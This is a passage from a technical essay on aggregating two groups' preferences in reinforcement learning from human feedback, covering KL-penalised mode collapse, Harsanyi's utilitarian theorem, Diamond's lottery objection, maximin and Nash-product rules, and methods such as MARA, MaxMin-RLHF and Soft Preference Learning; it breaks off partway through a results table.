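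We can plot each output as a point, with $r_1$ on the horizontal axis and $r_2$ on the vertical axis. For quadratic rewards, the points form a curve from $(0,-1)$ through $(-0.25,-0.25)$ to $(-1,0)$. It bulges up and to the right of the straight line between its ends, whose midpoint is $(-0.5,-0.5)$. For linear rewards, the curve is that straight line. For bumps of width 0.1, the curve starts at $(1,0)$, runs almost along the horizontal axis to the origin, and then goes up the vertical axis to $(0,1)$. Every output is still Pareto-optimal in all three cases.

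Outputs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope $-(1-w)/w$. The sum is largest where this line, moved up and to the right, last touches the curve. If the curve bulges outward, the line last touches it at a single point, which moves gradually as the line tilts, so each output has a weight that selects it. If the curve bends inward, the line last touches it at or near an end, and tilting the line makes the point of contact jump. At $s=0.4$, the best output moves gradually from 0 to 0.06 as $w$ rises to 1/2, then jumps to 0.94, so no weight selects an output between 0.06 and 0.94.

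Suppose a coin flip between two outputs gives both sides a higher expected reward than some third output. The flip's weighted sum is then higher too, whatever the weights. That sum is the average of the two outputs' weighted sums, so at least one of them must have a higher weighted sum than the third.

The developers lose nothing by this if they can randomise, because they then have no reason to want the middle output at $s=0.4$. But if they must give everyone the same answer, they may well prefer 0.46 for each side to 1 for one side and 0.04 for the other, and no choice of fixed weights will produce the middle output.

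Fixed weights also don't give good control over the mixture of the two ends. Without a penalty, every division of probability between the peaks scores the same at $w=1/2$, and at any other weight all the probability goes to one peak. With a KL penalty, each weight gives a different mixture, but the useful weights are close together. For example, with narrow peaks, $\beta=0.01$ and a uniform reference, a 70–30 split in favour of long answers requires $w=0.504$.

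The logarithm of a Gaussian bump is the quadratic reward divided by $2s^2$, so a developer who adds the logarithms of the two scores gets a compromise, while one who adds the raw scores gets one of the ends if the bumps are narrow and the weights unequal. Taking logarithms does not change how either score ranks outputs, so we cannot tell from rankings alone which behaviour is correct.

### Concentration in the penalised target

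The enormous ratio between the narrow peaks is an example of the concentration that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes to the objective itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues call a target distribution multimodal if all high-reward outputs have high probability, and they show that common settings rarely satisfy this.

Their worked example has two peaks, with rewards of 0.75 and 1. The peak with the lower reward is more likely under the reference policy, with a log-probability of −4.05 compared with −5.95 for the other. The peaks are equally high when $\beta$ equals the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, $0.25/1.90$, or about 0.13. As this predicts, the higher peak in their simulation changed somewhere between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. When the rewards are unequal, $\beta$ mostly determines which peak dominates, and only a narrow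 range of values keeps both.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that this balance holds among all good outputs. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ and picks an anchor $z$, the output most likely under the reference policy among those that score at least $\tau$. Every output $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

$$R(z)+\beta\,\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

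The extra term cancels the reference policy's preference for $z$. Substituting this term into the tilted distribution gives every output above the threshold the same probability. Outputs below the threshold keep their old rewards.

With two bumps of width 0.1 and $w=0.6$, a threshold of 0.35 admits both peaks, but a threshold of 0.45 excludes the shorter one entirely. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether outputs favoured by the reward with 40% of the weight are included. MARA also uses only the total reward. With quadratic rewards at equal weights, the ends of the interval have the lowest totals, so any threshold low enough to admit them admits everything. The method can restore variety among outputs with high totals, but it cannot recover the outputs that score highest on each reward when their totals are low.

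GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues first tested MARA on a task with an exact tie. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The tilted distribution explains why 1 stayed ahead, but it keeps the starting model's ratio between the two numbers. Unless the starting model already favoured 1 extremely strongly, training must have overshot its target distribution.

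The gains were smaller on open-ended chat. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a learned reward model and counted functionally distinct answers. RLOO, a standard policy-gradient method, averaged 3.88 and MARA averaged 4.14. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.24, so the difference could be noise. MARA with the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,q)$, as its penalty reached 4.62 and also scored highest on a reward model not used in training (1.60, against 1.28 for RLOO). A measure of semantic diversity did not improve with either version of MARA.

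Like *Beyond Mode Collapse*, *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) blames the standard KL direction. It also argues that researchers have neglected the alternatives. We can check how much the direction of the penalty matters using two outputs, with rewards 0.4 and 0.6, and a uniform reference. At $\beta=0.01$, the usual penalty gives the worse output a probability of about two in a billion. With the reversed penalty, the optimal probability is $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-R(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This gives the worse output a probability of 2.4%.

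So the penalty's direction matters a great deal when rewards differ by many times $\beta$, but not when they tie exactly, because both penalties then keep the reference ratio. Reversing the direction doesn't prevent concentration altogether, since the worse output's share still shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$.

### Ties during training

When two peaks tie, dropping one of them barely lowers the objective. A policy that matches the tilted distribution on one of two equal peaks and drops the other has a divergence of $\log 2$ from that distribution, so it loses only $\beta\log 2$ on the objective. At $\beta=0.01$ that is 0.007, on a total that ranges from 0 to 0.5 across the interval. A small imperfection in training can easily outweigh this loss.

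*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes one such mechanism. It models training as smooth gradient ascent on the logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) of a policy over finitely many outputs. The ratio of two outputs' probabilities then changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j,$$

where $a_i$, the advantage, is output $i$'s reward minus the policy's current average reward. Two good outputs with equal rewards have equal advantages, so whichever is more probable gets the larger push and pulls further ahead.

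Collapse is not inevitable when rewards are equal, although the paper concludes that it is. If every output ties, as with linear rewards at equal weights, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. If two good outputs tie and a worse one remains, the drift towards one of the good outputs becomes very slow as the worse one disappears, though it never quite stops. Solving the equations for rewards of 1, 1 and 0 shows that, once the worse output is already rare, its probability must fall about another 450-fold before a 60–40 split between the good outputs becomes 90–10.

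The paper also states that the equation holds with KL regularisation, although the derivation contains no KL term. With the penalty, each output's effective reward is $r-\beta\log(p/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which falls as the output becomes more probable. The ratios stop changing when the effective reward is the same for every output, which happens only at the tilted distribution.

Experiments show more collapse than the optimum alone explains. In one grid task, two destinations have the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. A policy that chose evenly among successful paths would reach the destination with 7 paths one time in six. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time.

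The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each output's reward by the output's current probability, which GRPO can estimate from how often the output appears in a group of samples. Rare outputs then get as strong a push as common ones, and the stationary policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reward. If the interval is reduced to its two narrow peaks, with totals of 0.4 and 0.6, the policy splits 40–60 between them, matching the weights.

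This attractive result depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to both totals makes the shares 47% and 53%, although nobody's preferences have changed. The Bradley–Terry model determines only differences between rewards, so a reward model fitted with it has no natural zero. The quadratic rewards are negative, so the method could not use them without such a shift.

Inverse probability scaling did work well on problems with a countable set of right answers. On HypoSpace, a benchmark in which language models must list all the hypotheses consistent with some observations, it recovered 44% of the valid causal graphs, against 16% for GRPO, and 90% of the valid three-dimensional structures, against 32%. But the method needs repeated outputs to estimate frequencies, and with groups of four samples the causal-graph figure dropped to 18%. Long free-form answers hardly ever repeat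 word for word, so every answer in a group would have the same estimated frequency, and the correction would do nothing unless someone first sorted the answers into types.

The results on molecule design are harder to interpret. On the ALL-AMIDE task, the baseline REINVENT found about one good molecule within its budget of 5,000 reward evaluations, while the new method found 1,478. But when GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task of the same name at the same reward threshold, it found its first 100 good molecules within about 1,430 evaluations. The two setups evidently differ, and a weak baseline may account for part of the new method's gain. MARA's improvement on that task was small, from 5,433 molecules to 5,635.

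Training can also drop good outputs because the policy cannot represent the target. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three valid and two invalid, in which the reference policy is right half the time. One candidate policy keeps the valid outputs in nearly their original proportions but is wrong 7% of the time, while the other puts 88% on a single valid output and is wrong only 2% of the time. The narrow policy's divergence penalty is larger by $0.78\beta$ and its reward is higher by 0.05, so it scores better overall whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. A small $\beta$ therefore favours the narrow policy if the model's structure makes it hard to be both varied and almost always right.

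In Dymetman's experiment with three-token sequences, the policy couldn't link the last token to the first, but this restriction alone did not force the collapse. At small $\beta$, the trained policy's total variation distance (on a scale from 0 to 1) from the ideal, which is the reference policy limited to valid outputs, was about 0.67. A policy with the same restriction, fitted directly to that ideal, had a distance of 0.37. Without the restriction, the collapse at small $\beta$ was much milder if training started from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$. The order in which developers lower the penalty may therefore matter, although the evidence comes from a problem with only 27 possible sequences.

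### Full support and tiny probabilities

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* relies on a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to prevent collapse, but its proof guarantees only *full support*, meaning that every output keeps some probability. That probability can be tiny. If the total rewards span a range $R$, the formula for the tilted distribution guarantees each output at least $e^{-R/\beta}$ times its reference probability, which is a factor of only $e^{-100}$ for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.01$. In the linear example at $w=0.6$ and the same $\beta$, about 45 outputs in a million come from the shorter half of the interval. With narrow peaks, a sample of a million answers would probably contain no short ones.

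Full support therefore rules out collapse only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. This guarantee has some value, because under the formula a later change of weights can make an output likely again only if its probability is above zero. But training also relies on samples, and an output that the policy produces once in 400 million draws will in practice never be graded.

The entropy bonus makes the concentration milder without removing it. According to a derivation by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, adding a bonus of strength $\eta$ changes the target to

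$$p^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{R(y)/(\beta+\eta)}.$$

The bonus weakens the effect of the rewards, as a larger $\beta$ would, and also flattens the reference policy. With $\eta=\beta$, a nine-to-one imbalance between tied outputs becomes three to one. For the narrow peaks at $w=0.6$ and $\beta=0.01$, the density ratio drops from about 485 million to about 22,000, and roughly one answer in 18,000 is short.

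## One prize for two people: the case for a weighted sum and its rivals

With quadratic rewards, the weighted sum led to a compromise because there were outputs between the two favourites, but such outputs don't always exist. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) imagines having one spare ticket to a Mozart concert and several friends who might like it. With only two friends, the model has two possible outputs: give this prize to person 1 or to person 2. Each person's reward is 1 for getting the prize and 0 otherwise.

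The only remaining choice is the probability $p$ that person 2 gets the prize. The expected rewards are $1-p$ for person 1 and $p$ for person 2, so the weighted sum is $(1-w)(1-p)+wp$, a straight line in $p$. If $w$ is above 1/2, person 2 should always get the prize, and if it is below 1/2, person 1 should. At exactly 1/2, every value of $p$ gives the same total.

With a KL penalty, outputs with equal weighted reward keep their relative odds from the reference policy, so the optimum at equal weights is a fair coin toss only if the reference policy is uniform. Even then, at $\beta=0.01$, raising $w$ from 0.5 to only 0.51 makes the optimal policy give person 2 the prize 88% of the time.

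### Harsanyi's theorem

The strongest argument for using a weighted sum anyway is a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem concerns lotteries over outcomes, and it applies to choosing a policy because a policy is a lottery over outputs.

The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall does too. *Independence*, the axiom that causes the trouble later, means that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. The theorem also assumes *ex ante Pareto*, which means that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows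 that the overall value of a lottery is a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities, with positive weights.

The proof for two people is short. This version condenses the one by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Set each person's utility at 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. Let $W(a,b)$ be the overall value when person 1 has utility $a$ and person 2 has utility $b$, with $W(0,0)=0$. Now compare two lotteries:

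- a coin toss between $(a,b)$ and $(0,0)$;
- a coin toss between $(a,0)$ and $(0,b)$.

Person 1 has a half chance of $a$ in both, and person 2 has a half chance of $b$ in both. Neither has any reason to prefer one lottery, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Taking expected values and multiplying by two gives

$$W(a,b)=W(a,0)+W(0,b).$$

The utility scale does the rest. To say that an outcome has utility $a$ for person 1 means that person 1 is indifferent between that outcome and a chance $a$ of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise. Person 2 gets 0 either way, so ex ante Pareto gives $W(a,0)=a\,W(1,0)$. The same argument for person 2 leads to

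$$W(a,b)=a\,W(1,0)+b\,W(0,1),$$

which is a weighted sum. (Some of these outcomes may not be on offer. Both people cannot get the prize, for instance, but we can still ask how good it would be if they did.)

Some egalitarians would object to the comparison of the two lotteries. If $a=b=1$, the first lottery leaves both people well off or both badly off, while the second always leaves one well off and the other badly off. Someone who cares about equal outcomes may prefer the first, and must then give up ex ante Pareto, because both people are indifferent between the lotteries.

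The premises guarantee that weights exist but do not determine their values. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so we can choose units that make both weights equal to 1. It is also unclear what the utility numbers measure. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that the economist Amartya Sen considered Harsanyi's result "primarily a representation theorem". On this view, the result shows that the overall ranking can be written as a sum of certain numbers, but not that those numbers measure how well off people are.

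### Diamond's objection

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond (1967) objected that the weighted sum gives the same score to handing someone the prize and tossing a coin for it. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses the example of one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should hold a lottery. But at equal weights, giving the kidney to patient 1 scores $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0=\tfrac12$, and a fair lottery also scores $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

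Diamond objected to independence as an axiom for the overall ranking. If it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, independence and the other axioms imply that any lottery between the two outcomes is just as good. He thought the fair lottery was better because it gives both patients a "fair shake".

Harsanyi answered that social choices should meet the same axioms of rationality as individual ones. *Fairness and utilitarianism without independence* rejects this, arguing that principles for social decisions should come from social norms such as fairness, not from how individuals choose for themselves.

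Diamond's side has to explain why the hospital should stop after one toss. Suppose the coin picks patient 1. If a fair toss is better than giving the kidney to patient 1, it seems that the hospital should toss again, and go on tossing forever. The natural answer is that patient 2 has now had a fair chance, so the situation has changed. But then "patient 1 gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "patient 1 gets the kidney because the doctor said so" are different outcomes, and the first can have a higher value.

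Bradley and Stefánsson attribute this response to the philosopher John Broome, and it makes the preference for a lottery compatible with expected utility. They think there is some truth in it, but that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction. For individuals, they favour a theory in which chances themselves have value, so that a half chance of a kidney can be worth more than half as much as a kidney. If it is worth 0.6, a fair lottery has an equal-weight total of 0.6 and beats giving the kidney to either patient. *Fairness in utilitarianism* also analyses Diamond's example by giving the individuals preferences about fairness.

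A reward model that scores only the finished answer can't capture Broome's distinction, because it gives "person 1 gets the prize" the same score whether the policy produces that answer half the time or every time. But the policy could also write "toss a coin for it", which is a single output with its own scores. If both reward models give this answer 0.6, it has the highest weighted sum for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Proposing a coin toss is then the compromise output, even though the prize itself can't be divided.

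### Comparing the scales

Diamond's example assumes that the two patients benefit equally. Harsanyi's concert ticket raises the harder question of who would enjoy it more, and a weighted sum needs an answer. Multiply $r_2$ by 3 in the quadratic example and keep equal weights. The total becomes

$$-\tfrac12 y^2-\tfrac32(1-y)^2,$$

which is highest at $y=3/4$ instead of 1/2. In general, multiplying $r_2$ by $c$ has the same effect on the best output as changing its weight from $w$ to $cw/(1-w+cw)$. So "equal weights" has no definite meaning until somebody has fixed the units. With the prize, tripling $r_2$ at equal weights turns a tie into a rule that person 2 always gets it.

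In his article on interpersonal comparisons, Harsanyi accepts that a sum requires comparing utility differences between people. Within one person, choices between lotteries are enough to compare them. If you prefer an even chance of A′ and B to an even chance of B′ and A, then moving from A to A′ is worth more to you than moving from B to B′. But these choices can't show how your gains compare with somebody else's. Harsanyi thinks we estimate that from what we know of people's circumstances and psychology. He expects some serious mistakes, especially across cultures, but does not think they make the comparisons meaningless.

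The unit of a learned reward depends mostly on how consistent the annotators are. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes reward learning as fitting $P(y\succ y')=F(r(y)-r(y'))$, where the function $F$ encodes assumptions about noise in people's comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function for $F$, so a reward gap of 1 means that annotators choose the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time.

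Suppose that annotators in the first group prefer the shortest answer to the longest in 75% of comparisons, while the second group prefers the longest in 90%. The fitted reward gaps between these two answers are $\log 3\approx1.10$ and $\log 9\approx2.20$, so the second reward has twice the scale of the first. If both curves are quadratic, equal weights now give $y=2/3$. The second group may care more about length, but it may also have been more careful or had an easier task. Replacing logistic noise with normally distributed noise changes $y$ to 0.655, even though the data are the same.

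This also weakens the link between Harsanyi's theorem and practice. The theorem supports a weighted sum of utilities measured by choices between lotteries, but annotators usually choose between texts. A Bradley–Terry reward matches such a utility only if the noise in annotators' choices acts on the same scale as the utility. Even then, a difference in noise between two groups looks like a difference in how much they care.

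One remedy is to divide each reward by its range, so that the gap between best and worst is 1 for everybody. This assumes that everyone's gap matters equally. It also makes the result depend on which outputs are included when measuring the ranges. In the original quadratic example, both ranges are 1. Suppose we add one terrible output that nobody proposes to use, which scores −3 on $r_2$ and between −1 and 0 on $r_1$. The range of $r_2$ becomes 3, so normalising divides $r_2$ by 3. The second group loses influence, and the best output at equal weights moves from 1/2 to 1/4.

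### Maximin and the Nash product

The two best-known rivals to a weighted sum are maximin and the Nash product. *Maximin* maximises the lower of the two expected rewards. Harsanyi notes that it requires comparing the two sides' levels, because we have to know who is worse off. The *Nash product*, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies the two sides' expected gains over a baseline, which here is each side's worst output.

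With quadratic rewards, maximin gives $y=1/2$, where the two losses are equal. The Nash product is

$$\big(1-y^2\big)\big(1-(1-y)^2\big),$$

which is also highest at 1/2. Giving the second side a weight as an exponent changes this less than it changes the weighted sum. At $w=0.8$ the best output is about 0.70, compared with 0.8 for the sum.

So a developer who dislikes the compromise in that example cannot avoid it by choosing a fairer rule. A lottery gives both sides a lower expected reward than a fixed output equal to the lottery's mean, so any rule that increases with both rewards ranks that fixed output higher. If the rule also treats the two sides alike and ranks balanced rewards above unbalanced ones, the best fixed output is 1/2.

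With the prize, the rules come apart. Maximin maximises the smaller of $1-p$ and $p$, which gives $p=1/2$, Diamond's fair lottery. The weighted Nash product is $(1-p)^{1-w}p^{w}$. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{w}{p}=\frac{1-w}{1-p},$$

so $p=w$. A person with 30% of the weight gets the prize 30% of the time, instead of never. The table shows the results at equal weights without a KL penalty, before and after tripling $r_2$.

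| Rule | Quadratic | Quadratic, $r_2$ tripled | Prize | Prize, $r_2$ tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1/2 | 3/4 | any lottery | person 2 always |
| Maximin | 1/2 | 0.63 | even lottery | person 2 one time in four |
| Nash product | 1/2 | 1/2 | even lottery | even lottery |

When the prize is indivisible, maximin has the strange effect of giving it less often to the person who values it more. If person 2 values it three times as much as person 1 does, a smaller chance for person 2 is enough to equalise their expected rewards.

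Rescaling a reward doesn't change which policy maximises the Nash product, because tripling one factor triples the product for every policy. The method therefore avoids comparing units, but it needs a baseline from which to measure each side's gains. If we again allow the terrible output that scores −3 on $r_2$, we measure the second side's gains from −3, and the best output moves from 1/2 to about 0.27. Dividing rewards by their range had nearly the same result.

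Maximin has a further problem with learned rewards, because they have no natural zero. Adding a constant to one group's reward doesn't change which output a weighted sum selects, but it can change which one maximin selects. In the quadratic example, adding 0.5 to $r_2$ moves the maximin output from 1/2 to 1/4, because the second group now looks better off. Anyone applying maximin to learned rewards therefore has to decide first which levels of the two groups' rewards correspond.

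Maximin has one practical advantage over the sum in the prize example. If the reference policy favours person 1 nine to one, the equally weighted sum leaves those odds unchanged at every $\beta$, while maximin gives an exactly even lottery for every $\beta$ below about 0.45.

### Why some rules require a lottery

Maximin and the Nash product can require a lottery only if we apply them to expected rewards. Write $R_i(q)$ for the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r_i(y)]$ and compare

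$$f\big(R_1(q),R_2(q)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[f(r_1(y),r_2(y))\big].$$

The second is the expected value of a single score per output, so it never requires a lottery, however complicated $f$ is. The same is true of the weighted sum, and it remains true if a developer instead uses the minimum of the two scores as the training reward.

In the prize example, each output leaves one person with nothing, so the minimum of the two rewards is 0 for both outputs, and every policy has an expected minimum of 0. But the minimum of the expected rewards is 1/2 for a policy that flips a fair coin and 0 for one that always favours the same person. The minimum is a concave function, and by Jensen's inequality, a concave function of the expected rewards is at least as large as the expected value of the function. Randomising is worthwhile when the gap between these two quantities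 is large enough.

We can see how this works in training from the gradient:

$$\nabla f(R_1,R_2)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial R_1}\nabla R_1+\frac{\partial f}{\partial R_2}\nabla R_2.$$

At each step, this is the gradient of a weighted sum, but the weights change as the policy changes. For the logarithm of the weighted Nash product, they are $(1-w)/(1-p)$ on $r_1$ and $w/p$ on $r_2$. Take $w=0.7$ and suppose training has overshot to $p=0.9$. The weights are then 3 on person 1's reward and 0.78 on person 2's, so the next step moves probability back to person 1. At $p=0.7$ both weights are 1 and the gradients of the two rewards cancel. If the weights were fixed at 1, the gradients would cancel at every $p$, so nothing would move the policy towards 0.7.

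The two orders of calculation correspond to what Mongin and Pivato (2018) call the ex ante and ex post approaches, which assess people's interests before and after chance decides the outcome, respectively. Bradley and Stefánsson show that a theory cannot favour Diamond's lottery if it first values each outcome without regard to its probability and then aggregates those values. Training on a score for each output follows the same two steps.

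Each alternative to the sum gives up one of Harsanyi's premises. A concave function of expected rewards can violate independence, since it can rank a mixture of two equally good outcomes above either one. The expectation of a nonlinear function of the rewards satisfies independence but can violate ex ante Pareto. Suppose the prize can also be split at a loss, giving each person a reward of 0.3. The expected minimum reward is 0.3 for splitting and 0 for a coin toss, so maximising it means splitting the prize. Yet both people would prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected reward of 0.5.

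Mongin and Pivato note that the ex ante and ex post criteria are compatible under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty. Sampling from a policy involves risk because the policy's probabilities are known. A weighted sum satisfies both criteria in this case, as we would expect from Harsanyi's theorem.

Even optimising a function of expected rewards doesn't guarantee varied answers to any one prompt, because training usually averages over prompts as well as answers. If two prompts each offer a prize, a model can give the first prize to person 1 every time and the second to person 2 every time. Both people then have an expected reward of 1/2 across the prompts, which satisfies maximin without any randomness.

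### Maximin for language models

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to the language models of that period. They start with a population divided into groups and argue that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons cannot serve them all. The fitted model approximates the average of the groups' preferences. In their main lemma, the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and group $u$'s own is at least

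$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data, $D$ bounds the size of the features on which the reward depends, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's preferences are from those of other groups. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. If one group has 10% of the data, the factor $1-\eta(u)$ is 0.9 for that group and 0.1 for the other. Chakraborty and colleagues then use the lemma to prove a lower bound on how much worse the resulting policy is for a group than a policy trained for that group alone. They call this an impossibility result.

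The formula above corrects the version printed at the conference, in which Chakraborty and colleagues used a bound based on the group's average distance from all the groups. Rui Yang and Han Zhao later found a bug in the proof. To see how an average distance can fail, suppose three equally large groups prefer answer A to answer B in 90%, 50% and 10% of comparisons. The pooled rate is 50%, the same as the middle group's, so that group has no mismatch even though its average distance from the groups is well above zero. The corrected lemma requires $\epsilon$ to be positive, which excludes the middle group.

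"Impossibility" is also a strong word for what the theorem establishes. It compares the single-reward policy with a policy made for one group. When groups conflict, any shared policy can fall short of a policy made for one of them, and this includes a maximin policy. In the quadratic example, the maximin output scores 0.25 lower for each side than that side's best output. The theorem gives a reason to distrust pooled rewards, but it does not show that maximin does better.

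The method first recovers the groups by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best explains that person's comparisons, refitting each reward model to its assigned annotators, and repeating the two steps. It then trains the policy by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the policy to raise that group's reward, with a KL penalty. In the prize example, this would push $p$ up whenever it was below 1/2 and down whenever it was above.

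A first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the comparison data, 80% of people preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but wordy reviews, while maximin produced positive, short ones. The experiment is a weak test of conflict because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority was indifferent to sentiment, so a short positive review suits both groups. An equally weighted sum of two accurate rewards would favour such a review too.

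The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The researchers first measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were the same size, its accuracy was 67% for one and 70% for the other. When one group was twice as large, accuracy for the minority fell to 49%, no better than guessing, and at ten to one it was 42%. When the researchers fitted two reward models instead, the method had sorted all the annotators correctly after four rounds.

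They then trained policies for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original model. Each cell below gives the win rate for group A, the majority in the ten-to-one data, followed by the win rate for group B.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, two rewards | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
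| One reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

In all three pairs, the minority does 10 to 15 points worse under the ten-to-one reward than under maximin. Maximin's advantage over a single reward fitted to equal groups is less certain. If each of the 50 evaluation prompts counts once, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

These results do not isolate the effect of maximin, because the maximin policy used two separate rewards while the comparison policies all used one pooled reward. A comparison with a policy trained on an equally weighted sum of the same two rewards would have shown how much of the gain came from the maximin rule and how much from separating the groups. Both groups also preferred the maximin model to the original, so, unlike with the prize, both could gain at once. Win rates average over answers, so they cannot show whether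 the model found compromises or sometimes wrote for one group and sometimes for the other.

Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, which optimises a policy directly against pairwise preferences, without scalar rewards. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash product. They report that the method has optimal welfare guarantees when pairwise preferences are the only information available. But in the prize example, without a KL penalty, it behaves like the weighted sum. If 60% of people want person 2 to have the prize, the policy that always gives it to person 2 wins a majority against every other policy, so person 1 never gets it.

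## One reward model fitted to a divided public

The maximin experiments compared two separate reward models with a single one fitted to everybody's comparisons. It is more common to fit a single model and ignore who made which comparison. This gives each output one score, as averaging people's rewards does, but the two methods can favour different outputs because averaging requires knowing how much each person gains or loses, and pooled comparisons record only which output won.

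### Two answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of annotators prefers A. The best Bradley–Terry fit is $r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this gap into the tilted distribution gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With an even reference policy, the optimum produces A this often:

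| Share who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | all but 1 in 400 million billion |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | effectively always |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, in the form $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, because DPO has the same optimum. They give the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the majority's odds to a power between 10 and 100.

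With more than two answers, the formula holds only if a single set of scores can reproduce everyone's choices. This is a strong assumption. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose the other three options. If the assumption holds and the reference model gives all four options equal probability, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ recommends the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

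Whether this is a fault depends on why the annotators disagreed. A 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people firmly want A and 40% firmly want B. It could also mean that everyone slightly prefers A and picks B by mistake 40% of the time. The fitted reward is the same in both cases, but in the second, giving everyone A is right. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. They used chat data in which annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of that disagreement to random error.

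### Separating diversity from the reference policy

The remedy in *Diverse Preference Learning*, called Soft Preference Learning (SPL), is a much larger version of the entropy bonus that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues analysed. Write $\alpha$ for the total weight on entropy, which is $\beta$ from the KL penalty plus the strength of the bonus. The optimum for two answers becomes

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}.$$

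At $\alpha=1$ the exponent on $p$ is 1, so the policy reproduces the split of opinion except for a weakened pull towards the reference. Suppose 60% of people prefer A but the reference favours B nine to one. The standard objective gives A a probability of 86% at $\beta=0.1$ and 14% at $\beta=1$, while SPL with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ gives it 55%.

The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole answers. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens the probabilities for each token, which soon produces nonsense. In one test, Slocum and colleagues asked models for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model kept giving the doctor the same name, and raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 produced many strings that weren't words. SPL at a temperature of 2 gave more varied stories with much less nonsense.

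They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and let it try each mathematics problem up to 128 times. The table gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer. GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems, and MATH is harder.

| Method | GSM8K, hard | MATH, hard | GSM8K, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.8% | 28.0% | 85.3% |
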